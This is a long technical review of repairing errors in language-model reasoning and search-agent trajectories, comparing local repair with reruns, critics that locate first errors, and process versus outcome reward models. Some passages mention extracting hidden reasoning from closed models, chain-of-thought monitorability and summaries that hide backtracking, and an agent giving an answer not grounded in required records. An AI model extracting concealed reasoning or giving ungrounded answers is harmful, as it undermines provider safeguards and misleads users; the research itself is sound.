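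Inserted text can strongly affect a model's answers. Liao and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a correct derivation as its opening step, and the model answered 94.8% of the problems correctly. When they changed the result in that derivation by 1 or 10, accuracy fell to 28.5%. The correct version already contained the solution, so the test mainly shows how readily the model relies on text presented as its own reasoning. That reliance would make a good repair more effective, but a bad one could greatly reduce accuracy.

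Access to partial reasoning can also save tokens. For each problem, Liao and colleagues sampled 64 openings of 512 tokens, scored them with a process reward model and completed only the 16 highest-scoring ones. A majority vote among those 16 was about as accurate as a vote among 64 full solutions, and the method used less than 30% of the tokens. A developer can cap a closed model's output, but OpenAI warns that the model may reach the limit while still reasoning, in which case the developer would pay for the tokens and receive no text to score.

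### Repair at a tool call

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted changes to conversation history. On Claude Fable 5.2, the API checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before each block of encrypted reasoning have changed since the model produced it. If they have, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen that option, removes the affected reasoning. The same check applies to Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for accounts created since August 31, 2026. From GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI's API removes reasoning if the developer has edited or inserted something before it.

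The published rules protect only the reasoning that comes after a change, and local repair discards that reasoning. So if the developer runs the search, the rules appear to allow a repair that cuts the history at a tool call and continues with a different result.

In the wrong-film trajectory, the developer could keep steps 1 and 2, replace the article about the 1994 film with the one about the 1958 film, and let the model redo everything after that. The encrypted reasoning from step 1 would still be valid because nothing before it has changed. For the misread document, the developer could return to step 6 and have the model write step 7 again.

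| Repair | Open-weight model | Closed model, with the developer running the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the document at step 3 and redo the rest | Yes | Yes, by cutting the history after step 2 |
| Redo step 7 from its beginning | Yes | Yes, by cutting the history after step 6 |
| Change one sentence within step 7 and continue | Yes | No |
| Replace the document at step 3 and keep the later reasoning | Yes | No, the API rejects or removes that reasoning |

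The last column follows from OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. Google's beta guide requires developers who manage the history themselves to resend every thought unchanged, so it is less clear whether Google's API would accept a shortened history. Results from the built-in Google Search can carry their own signatures, which developers must also return, so replacing one of those results with another document would probably fail.

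Developers can therefore make local repairs to a closed model's work at the boundaries between tool calls. This works better for search agents than for mathematics, where the model may solve the entire problem in one stretch of hidden reasoning. The developer also has to know which tool call to return to.

### Why providers hide the reasoning

Anthropic's main stated reason is to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. According to its help page, some groups use thousands of fake accounts to copy the abilities of advanced models, and reasoning is especially valuable to them. Anthropic argues that the copies can gain those abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI also says it removes reasoning from altered conversations to guard against distillation.

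The second reason is privacy. Reasoning can contain private information that a person wouldn't notice when checking an encrypted transcript. On some of its newest models, Anthropic therefore lets only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, reuse it. This restriction helps protect the contents of a leaked transcript, but it doesn't explain why customers can't read the reasoning from their own requests.

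The restrictions also affect legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have good reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening a long history, and offers other ways to do it. Liao and colleagues object that closed APIs prevent a proper test of self-correction. Wang and colleagues complain that hidden reasoning makes it harder to train a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning, but providers want to prevent that use.

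A critic that reads a model's reasoning steps needs the same text that someone could use to copy the model, so a provider can't easily release the text for error correction without also helping copiers. Researchers have reported extracting hidden reasoning from closed models, but a correction method that relied on this would stop working whenever the provider blocked the extraction.

### A critic with privileged access

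The provider could run the critic itself. Anthropic already uses a second model to summarize Claude's reasoning, and a critic could run at the same stage, reading the entire trace without the developer receiving it.

Selected outsiders, such as the evaluators who sometimes see chains of thought, might also be able to correct a model's reasoning. But permission to read that reasoning during a test for dangerous capabilities wouldn't necessarily extend to correcting it when customers ask everyday questions. That would require continuing access and an agreement about the private information in the traces.

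A critic run by the provider would also have to limit what it passes on, because a detailed explanation of an error could reveal much of the reasoning around it. Of CRITIC-R1's four fields, the reason field may need to describe the hidden steps, but the fix can be a short instruction. In the example of the wrong film, "search again and check the year" would let the developer attempt a repair without seeing the trace.

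## How much is lost when a failed answer can only be rerun?

A user who sees only a wrong answer can run the question again, but can't keep the parts of the first attempt that were right. Comparing local repair with a full rerun on the same failures shows how much is lost. Jiao and colleagues made this comparison for search agents in their April 2026 test of Doctor-RAG.

### How Doctor-RAG chooses a repair

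Doctor-RAG starts from a finished trajectory whose answer doesn't exactly match the reference answer in the dataset. A diagnosis model reads the question, the trajectory and the reference answer, and returns an error type and the earliest point of failure. It makes these checks in order:

1. If the answer means the same as the reference but has a different form, such as "27" for "27 years old", the failure is a format error.
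2. If the retrieved documents contain enough facts to derive the reference answer, the failure is a reasoning error. The failure point is the first reasoning step that departs from a valid solution.
3. If the documents are insufficient although the generator made at least one valid query, the failure is a retriever error. The failure point is the block of documents that came back.
4. If flawed reasoning misdirected every query, the failure is a search error. The failure point is the first bad query.

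A valid query uses names from the question or from documents already retrieved. Both queries in the wrong-film trajectory are valid. If the model had instead assumed from memory that Breen directed the 1958 film and searched only for Breen's birthplace, that query would look equally well formed, but the failure would be a search error rather than a retriever error.

The error type determines the repair:

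| Error type | What the repair keeps | What it redoes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | The whole trajectory | Writes the answer in at least ten forms |
| Reasoning | The steps before the error, and all retrieved documents | Reasons again without a new search |
| Retriever | The steps before the failed documents | Rewrites each failed query at least three ways, retrieves more documents per query and answers again |
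| Search | The steps before the first bad query | Lists the facts it needs, marks those it already has and searches for the rest |

The diagnosis model uses the same base model as the generator, with extra training on diagnoses by the larger Qwen3.5-Plus. It agreed with Qwen3.5-Plus on the error type in 81.3% of cases. Agreement was highest for format errors (94.9%) and lowest for search errors (62.0%).

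### Repair rates

Jiao and colleagues collected failures from three search agents on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue (questions that each combine two to four facts). The agents were ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions; Search-o1, which adds search to long reasoning; and Search-R1. The table gives the percentage of failures that each method turned into exact matches, averaged over the question sets.

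| Model and agent | Rerun | Step-wise Retry | RAG-Critic | Doctor-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, ReAct | 12.2 | 8.1 | 13.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-o1 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 9.9 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReAct | 9.6 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Search-o1 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Search-R1 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.4 |

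Doctor-RAG beat the rerun in all six settings, by 3.2 to 12.7 points, though more than three quarters of the failures stayed wrong even in its best setting. It was also faster, taking 233 to 403 seconds to diagnose and repair all the failures from one agent on one question set, while rerunning them took 474 to 927 seconds. RAG-Critic, which makes a broad diagnosis and then plans a new run, took well over an hour in every case.

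Step-wise Retry checks the reasoning steps in order and keeps those that pass, but it did worse than a rerun in every row. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to its lack of an error type. Another likely reason is that a faulty step that passes the check stays in the trajectory, whereas a rerun might avoid it.

The type of error also seems to matter more than its location. The researchers report that repairing every failure in the same generic way lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points, and starting every repair from the beginning lowered it by 5 to 9, though their table shows smaller losses on MuSiQue (5.1 and 2.8 points). Similarly, in SearchAuditor's results, resuming from the chosen step helped only when combined with a specific instruction.

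A user couldn't expect these repair rates in practice, because Doctor-RAG uses the reference answers twice. First, they identify which answers failed, so no method in the test can spoil an answer that was already right. Second, the diagnosis model is given the reference answer at test time and told to assume it is correct. For the misread document, the model could check whether the documents support "Szeged". Without the reference answer, it would have to work out where Varga was born, which is the question the generator got wrong. The rerun isn't given the reference answer, so part of Doctor-RAG's lead may come from having that answer rather than from using the intermediate steps.

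Format errors also add to the lead. Answers with format errors were already right in substance, and the repair produces ten or more versions of each answer and counts as a success if any of them matches the reference. Doctor-RAG repaired 39.5% of format errors, compared with 24.1% of reasoning errors, 17.1% of retriever errors and 13.1% of search errors. Going by these rates, format errors made up roughly a quarter of the successful repairs, though they were only 12% of the failures in the diagnosis analysis.

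Wrong diagnoses lowered the repair rate only slightly. When Jiao and colleagues retried repairs on 587 failures that the diagnosis model had misclassified, this time using labels from Qwen3.5-Plus, the repair rate rose from 17.2% to 19.8%. Most of the misclassifications confused retriever errors with search errors, and the repairs for both involve searching again.

### The arithmetic of a ten-step trajectory

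A simple model shows when keeping the early steps helps. Suppose a trajectory has n steps, each step is independently right with probability p, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. A rerun succeeds with probability pⁿ. If the first error is at step k, local repair only has to get the last n − k + 1 steps right, so it succeeds with probability pⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹.

If each of ten steps succeeds with probability p = 0.9, a full rerun succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while repair from step 8 redoes only three steps and succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9³).

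The repair also needs the right location. Suppose the critic finds it with probability q, and a wrong location always ruins the repair. Local repair then beats a rerun when

q · pⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ > pⁿ, which simplifies to q > pᵏ⁻¹

For an error at step 8, a rerun has a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance of getting the first seven steps right again, so the critic has to be right more often than that.

| First error at step | Repair succeeds, with the right location | Accuracy needed to match a rerun |
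| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 39% | 90% |
| 4 | 48% | 73% |
| 6 | 59% | 59% |
| 8 | 73% | 48% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% |

In this model, the first error is more likely to come early than late, because it can come late only if all the earlier steps were correct. Averaged over all failures, repair succeeds about 54% of the time when the first error is always located correctly. A critic that is equally accurate at every step needs to locate the error correctly about 65% of the time for repair to match a rerun.

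The model underestimates the success of repairs that start too early. If the error is at step 8 and the repair starts at step 5, the generator redoes three sound steps unnecessarily but still succeeds 53% of the time. A repair that starts after step 8 keeps the mistake. When the critic's estimate of the error's location is uncertain, the repair should therefore start earlier. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, accordingly treats locating the error and choosing where to resume as separate decisions.

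Several reruns can make up for the missing steps if the user can recognize a right answer. Three independent reruns produce at least one right answer 72% of the time, about as often as one repair from step 8, but they take 30 steps instead of three. If errors are independent, the main loss is the extra computing time.

### When reruns repeat the error

Many errors have causes that a rerun doesn't remove. If the retriever ranks the 1994 film first for a given query, it will probably do so again the next time the model sends that query. Resuming from the search with the same query would fail too. Fixing the error requires changing the query, but a user who sees only the answer "Trieste" doesn't know that.

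*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reruns fix or repeat failures in systems where several language-model agents work together on web tasks. The researchers report 536 failures and 54 successes from 600 runs. At that success rate, three reruns would fix about 25% of the failures if every task were equally hard and the runs were independent. In the experiment, three reruns fixed 6.9%, and a single rerun reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. The model ran at temperature 0, the least random setting, so reruns at a higher temperature might repeat the same failure less often.

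One targeted intervention fixed 20.15% of failed runs. A judge checked each step for symptoms such as repeated actions or an unresolved runtime problem. When it found one, the system restored the run up to that point, added an instruction about the symptom and continued. A single intervention at a random step, without that evidence, fixed only 3.73%, so keeping part of the run helped little by itself. Luan and colleagues tested the method only on failed runs, so the 20.15% doesn't account for any harm from interrupting successful ones.

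A user who reruns a question without knowing whether the first answer was wrong may well replace a right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers repeated each of the 54 successful runs three times, 85 of the 162 repeats failed. A rerun can also be right by luck. One question asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The rerun produced the accepted answer, 30%, along with an admission that it was based on general historical patterns instead of the required records.

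Failures on software tasks cluster in the same way. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and 68% of the runs succeeded. If every task had offered the same 68% chance, the agent would have solved about seven tasks in all eight runs and would almost certainly have solved every task at least once. It actually solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and never solved 28 others, so rerunning would do little for those 28.

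Some errors disappear on a second try, which can make a repair look better than it is. *MASIF* (2026) controls for this by resuming each run from the same point twice, once with the faulty step corrected and once with it unchanged. Correcting the step clearly rescued more failed runs in four of seven configurations. In another, a system solving math problems, resuming with the step unchanged rescued 42.1% of the failed runs, and correcting it brought no clear extra benefit. Doctor-RAG's comparison with a full rerun has no equivalent control.

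### How well models find the first mistake

The best-known evidence on locating errors comes from the 2023 paper *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. It used 2,186 chains of reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. The best model tested, GPT-4, located the first mistake (or correctly reported that there was none) in 52.9% of cases. When given the true location, PaLM 2 corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers by backtracking, depending on the task. Backtracking from a random location corrected 5% to 22%.

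The researchers then mixed true and false locations to simulate critics of varying accuracy. On most tasks, the gains on wrong answers exceeded the losses on right ones once the critic was about 60% to 70% accurate. This is close to the 65% in the ten-step model, although the 65% comes from comparing repair with a rerun, whereas the researchers compared repair with leaving the answers alone.

Even when the true location of a mistake is known, backtracking can lower accuracy if most answers are already right, because a chain with a mistake in it sometimes reaches the right answer anyway. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, backtracking corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, it would raise a generator's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%, with no net change at about 87%. The 6.7% figure is uncertain because it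 comes from only three of 45 right answers.

Newer models still have trouble locating errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first error in a student's solution even when given a reference solution. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 agent trajectories in which people marked the first mistake in every failed run. It concludes that models can learn this skill through training but don't acquire it from scale alone.

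Shen and colleagues questioned whether the marked mistake is the right place to intervene. They restored a coding agent to many points in 47 of its failed runs and let it continue repeatedly from each point. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the prefix value, V(hₜ), the probability of success given the history h up to step t and the remaining step budget. The decisive step is the one where this probability falls most.

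Four models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the failed runs and marked the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. That figure understates their accuracy because the measurement is noisy. In simulated repetitions, it recovered the same decisive step only 28% of the time. A more reliable result is that the agent's chance of success didn't fall at about two thirds of the steps the models marked. The two GPT-6 models also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

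Shen and colleagues also estimated what the agent would gain by abandoning a failing run and using its remaining steps to start over. Restarting at the point chosen from their measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model had marked as the mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 points. The measurements took hundreds of continuations per run, so the method isn't yet practical. But the result shows that intermediate steps can also make reruns more useful, because they can be used to decide when to give up, while a user who sees only the answer has to let the whole failed run finish before trying again.

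Two other findings limit what local repair could gain. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for most of the loss. The decisive step also tended to come early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In the ten-step model, repair from step 3 succeeds 43% of the time, compared with 35% for a rerun, and the critic has to be right 81% of the time for repair to match a rerun.

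### Repair and resampling in mathematics

In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-70B to label each step of its own solution as right or wrong, then rewrite the solution from the first wrong step. The model repeats this until it finds no more errors. After eight unsuccessful rounds, it goes back to the original solution and tries again, up to a limit.

This raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but only from 57.6% to 57.8% on MATH500, which is one extra problem out of 500. MATH500 accuracy had fallen to 53.4% after the first round. False alarms probably explain much of that drop, since about a third of the MATH500 solutions that the critic flagged had the right answer.

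Solving each problem 96 times and taking the most common answer worked better, scoring 94.8% on GSM8K and 64.6% on MATH500. This requires only final answers, so a user can do it with a closed model. However, on GSM8K it took 126,624 calls to the model, 21.5 times as many as the step-by-step repair.

A method can also use the intermediate steps without locating an error. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, cut a model's reasoning trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often signal a change of direction. They had the model continue from each cut to a new answer and took the most common answer. If the original solution went wrong only near the end, most of the continuations start before the error, so the most common answer can still be correct.

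The tests covered seven open-weight models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose by as much as 13.3 percentage points on the 2024 problems and 10 on the 2025 problems, but fell in a few cases, by up to 6.7 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is four problems. The answers also varied more when the model's original answer was wrong, which could help a critic detect errors without a reference answer.

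Hammoud and colleagues compared the vote with a single original solution, so the experiment doesn't show that continuing from intermediate points is better than rerunning the problem from the start the same number of times. The limit of 8,192 generated tokens per call may also have favored the continuations, because a solution continued from late in the trace could use more tokens in total than the original could.

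## Is checking every step better than judging the whole solution?

Critics often fail to find the first wrong step, so a developer might prefer a critic that judges the solution as a whole. In recent tests, judging whole solutions worked at least as well as step-by-step checking in many subjects. The whole-solution judges in these tests still read all the written steps before giving a single verdict, so the results don't show that a critic can do without the steps.

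### Outcome and process reward models

Researchers call a trained judge of this kind a verifier or reward model. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score and learns from labels showing only whether the final answer was right. A process reward model scores each step and learns from labels on the steps. Both are commonly used for best-of-N selection, where the generator writes N solutions to a question and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

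Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, define both for a question q and a solution with steps r₁, …, r_T, the last of which contains the answer. The outcome model estimates

f(q, r₁, …, r_T) ≈ P(the answer is right | q, r₁, …, r_T)

The process model scores each step from the question and the solution so far, and the lowest score becomes the score of the solution:

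sₜ ≈ P(step t is right | q, r₁, …, rₜ),  s = min(s₁, …, s_T)

The step scores can be combined by taking the lowest, the average or the product. Suppose 49 steps score 0.95 and one bad step scores 0.10. The lowest score is 0.10, which makes the bad step obvious, but the average is still 0.93. The product is 0.008, but multiplying also penalizes long solutions, since 50 steps that all score 0.95 have a product of only 0.08. Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between these methods, with the lowest score performing slightly better.

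Both outcome and process models can be discriminative, returning only a number, or generative, writing out a check before the verdict. A generative outcome model writes out its reasoning about the solution and ends with "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several checks. A generative process model checks the steps in order and stops at the first one it labels wrong.

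### Early results in mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained the generator with feedback on either steps or outcomes, and the two gave about the same final-answer accuracy. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues instead trained verifiers to choose between finished solutions, with people checking each step of the training examples. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the advantage of step labels in that experiment at about 8%.

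The second result helped establish the view that step-by-step checking is better, but it was expensive to obtain. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRM800K, the dataset from that project, needed 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 mathematics problems.

### Four verifiers in fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues tested whether the advantage extends beyond mathematics. They trained all four types of verifier under the same protocol. For mathematics, they trained the verifiers on PRM800K and tested them on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which experts marked the first error. For the broader test, they used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with solutions from five generators.

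| Type of verifier | Mathematics | Fourteen subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminative | Process model ahead overall | About equal |
| Generative | Outcome model slightly ahead | Outcome model clearly ahead |

The generative outcome model was the best of the four across the 14 subjects. It also led on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal questions, it beat the generative process model on one generator's solutions and roughly tied with it on another's. However, it took 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as either discriminative model.

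The comparison changes the quality of the step labels as well as the subject. People labeled the steps in the mathematics data, but Llama-3.1-70B labeled the steps in the 14 subjects. The outcome labels came from the answer key in both cases. The results therefore show that outcome models do better when a language model labels the steps, but not whether they would still do better if people carefully labeled the steps in law or medicine.

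### How false rejections add up

One explanation Lee and colleagues offer is that a process model's errors accumulate as solutions get longer, because a single rejected step is enough to reject the whole solution. If the process model wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, a sound 50-step solution passes with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Sound steps wrongly rejected | 10-step solution passes | 50-step solution passes | 100-step solution passes |
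| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

The verifier could wrongly reject only about 0.2% of sound steps if it were to pass 90% of sound 50-step solutions. The same error rate would reject fewer solutions if the errors clustered in a few of them. False rejections also affect best-of-N selection less when all the candidates are about equally long, since only their ranking matters. But a long, sound solution has more chances to receive one low score than a short, wrong one.

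Verifiers are still far from this accuracy. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports that its step-by-step verifier had a false rejection rate of 11.4% and a false acceptance rate of 9.7% on grade-school mathematics, where solutions are short. If the 11.4% applies to whole solutions and errors are independent, a sound solution ten times as long would pass only about 30% of the time. The number of checks, and so the cost, also grows in proportion to the number of steps.

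In a related result, Lee and colleagues prove that a process model's expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of the score, grows at least linearly with the number of steps. Their assumptions include a minimum amount of error per step and limited correlation between errors. The outcome model's error has a bound that doesn't depend on the solution's length. That bound requires an assumption about the variance of the outcome model's error, so it doesn't prove that a real outcome model can judge very long solutions well.

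The experiments support the theory better for the generative process model than for the discriminative one. Both did worse relative to the outcome models on longer solutions. But across subjects, the correlation between solution length and improvement over a majority vote was −0.61 for the generative model and only −0.06 for the discriminative one.

Long solutions also give the generator more chances to make a mistake and then correct it. Process models usually learn from data that treats everything after the first wrong step as wrong, so they tend to miss the recovery. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Process models did particularly badly on these solutions. Larger process models did worse than smaller ones, while larger outcome models did better. The test measures whether a verifier correctly predicts if the final answer is right, so it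 counts an objection to a wrong step as a mistake if the generator later recovered. The same objection might be useful to someone who wants to repair the steps.

### Noisy step labels

The other explanation is that process models learn from unreliable labels. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative process model got much worse. The generative process model was much more robust, so such noise doesn't explain why the generative model did badly in the 14 subjects.

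The generative process model's problem may lie in how the researchers selected its training data. They had a language model write checks of existing solutions and discarded every check that disagreed with the labels. A check of a long solution has to agree with many step labels, so few of those were kept. The generative process model had 94,156 training examples, mostly of shorter solutions, while the generative outcome model had 171,780. The process model gained least in the subjects where this filtering changed the lengths most. But when the researchers improved the labels or relaxed the filter, they kept more examples but accuracy didn't improve, so this explanation is uncertain.

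Rahman and colleagues found a way to get better step labels without paying people. They had a language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. In a sample of 788 steps that they labeled themselves, the vote agreed with them on 89%, compared with 76% for a single check. On ProcessBench, a process model trained on these labels scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks. (The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: finding the first error in flawed solutions and reporting no error in sound ones.)

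Giving the checking model the correct answer produced a slightly worse process model, with a score of 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer biases the check, so the model accepts flawed steps when a solution ends correctly and rejects sound steps when it doesn't.

### What outcome models read

The outcome reward models that Lee and colleagues tested take the full written solution as input, and "outcome" refers only to the labels they were trained on. Their success therefore doesn't show that a critic can work from the final answer alone. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, say that outcome verification judges the final answer without inspecting intermediate steps. That is true of a program that compares an answer with an answer key, but not of the models Lee and colleagues tested.

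Lee and colleagues also checked whether the outcome models use the steps. They took solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, and replaced everything before the final step with steps from other solutions. Accuracy fell considerably, and it fell more for the larger models. It should have changed little if the models had merely memorized which answers go with which questions. The replacement steps may have misled the models, so the drop doesn't measure how well they would do with no steps.

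To measure directly how much seeing the reasoning helps, researchers could give the same verifier the answer alone, then the final write-up, then the full reasoning trace. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. The closest is a 2026 evaluation by Algaba and colleagues, which *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes in general terms. The evaluation measured how much reasoning summaries and traces help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader could see the prompt, so a single figure for the value of the trace would be misleading.

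A summary is probably less useful than the trace. According to *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a provider's summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An explanation written for users can lose more, because it may aim at clarity or persuasion. The paper leaves measuring these losses to future work.

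Yeadon and colleagues ran a different comparison, in which the verifier always saw the written solution and sometimes also the right answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Physicists and language models labeled the first false step in each of the 237 solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight models then acted as verifiers, and the top two rows of the table show their averages.

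| What the verifier has | Balanced accuracy | First error located |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question and the written solution | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| The same, plus the right answer | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Only the final answer and the right answer | 88.8% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that the verifier flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. The bottom row shows a simple rule, rather than a language model, that flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the right one. This rule detected flawed solutions better than Claude Fable 5, which reached 84.4%, the highest score among verifiers that weren't given the right answer. But the rule can't locate an error, and a user who already had the right answer wouldn't need a correction.

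If a critic looks up the answer elsewhere and finds a wrong one, it is much less likely to catch a flawed solution. Yeadon and colleagues gave verifiers flawed solutions and told them that each solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The verifiers flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Strong models were affected too. Fable 5's rate fell from 83% without a reference answer to 19% with the wrong one.

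The reverse happened when the researchers paired sound solutions with a wrong reference answer. Verifiers flagged 58 percentage points more of them, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they blamed a step inside the reasoning. So a critic with a wrong reference answer can give a precise location for an error that doesn't exist. Because this experiment changed only the reference answer, it is strong evidence for the anchoring that Rahman and colleagues describe.

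### Right answers from unsound steps

Models often reach right answers through flawed arguments, which a critic that checks only the answer can't detect. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and on what counts as a flaw. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to find the area of a circle with radius 2 but uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr. It gets 4π, which happens to be the area as well. Human annotators reviewed responses to 2,500 problems in science, engineering and mathematics for the paper, and 17.0% of the responses had a right answer and a flawed derivation.

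Small models do worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and classed 50% to 69% of their right answers as resting on flawed reasoning. The share was highest on HotpotQA, averaging 68%. Reasoning counted as flawed if its quality score was below 0.8, so these figures depend on that cutoff.

*GRACE* (2026) reports that in tasks that require reasoning from a supplied text, 49.5% of solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. Some of these solutions used memorized facts instead of the text, and the facts happened to be right. Others made a mistake and then corrected it.

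Many of the flaws don't affect the conclusion. Of the 154 right answers that Yeadon and colleagues collected from frontier models, 24 came with a false step. In eight cases the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. In seven the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation error too small to change the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument. One of them treated two quantities as equal when they were about 11.79 and 11.85, but the question asked how many were below 14, so the count was still right.

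*Reasoning Jury* (2026) found a similar pattern when a panel of models examined Nemotron-3-Super's solutions to the 2026 AIME. Solutions with right answers had 0.99 defects on average, of which 0.17 were fatal. Those with wrong answers had 4.86, of which 2.31 were fatal.

When the goal is to correct answers, harmless flaws cause false alarms. A perfect step checker would flag 107 of the 237 physics solutions, including 24 with the right answer. Repairing every flagged solution would put about 16% of the right answers at risk to fix errors that rarely mattered. A critic therefore needs to judge both whether there is an error and whether it affects the conclusion.

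### Rewarding sound reasoning in training

Unsound reasoning matters more in training, because rewarding a lucky answer also reinforces the reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues trained two open models with a reward of 1 only if the answer was right and a verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the derivation sound. A comparison run used the same verifier but rewarded right answers regardless of the derivation. The table shows accuracy in percent for the larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

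| Test | Right answer only | Right answer and sound derivation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 28.85 | 37.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.61 | 30.73 |
| Beyond-AIME | 11.27 | 18.58 |
| SuperGPQA | 41.26 | 31.60 |
| Average of seven tests | 43.15 | 47.07 |

Accuracy rose by 7 to 9 points on the competition problems but fell by almost 10 points on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level questions in many disciplines. The smaller 8-billion-parameter model improved on all seven tests, including SuperGPQA, so the drop may be specific to one training run.

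The verifier didn't have to be very good at detecting lucky guesses. GPT-OSS-120B correctly judged only 45.9% of those in the benchmark, the best result of the eight verifiers tested. This figure probably understates its ability, because the researchers used GPT-OSS-120B to select the benchmark's examples and kept only those on which its repeated verdicts disagreed.

Rahman and colleagues also found that rewarding the process helped. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with their process model's verdicts averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when trained against the true answers. That process model wrote a rationale for each step as well as a verdict. With a version that gave only verdicts, the average was 44.1%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the rationales.

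### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, a method that trains a verifier to locate errors without using step labels as training data. The verifier writes out its reasoning about a solution, labels each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that last prediction. Checking the steps carefully makes the prediction more accurate, so training reinforces careful checking.

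With about 3,200 training solutions, TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. A 72-billion-parameter process model trained on step labels scored 78.3. The gain from TIPS depended on written reasoning. In an experiment with a related model, TIPS added 13.9 points when the verifier reasoned first and 0.7 when it only gave labels.

Fan and colleagues explain this with a bound on how much the verifier's written reasoning, Z, must reveal about the true step labels, Y. Let D be whether the answer is right, R what the verifier represents internally before it starts reasoning, and Pₑ its error rate in predicting D. Then

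I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

I stands for information and H for uncertainty, both in bits. H_b is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once all the step labels are known.

Suppose the verifier starts with one bit of uncertainty and ends up wrong 10% of the time, which makes the second term 0.47. In mathematics, sound steps nearly always lead to a right answer, so the last term might be 0.2, and the reasoning must then contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. In a search task, the agent can take only reasonable steps and still miss the crucial document. If that raises the last term to 0.6, the bound falls below zero and no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

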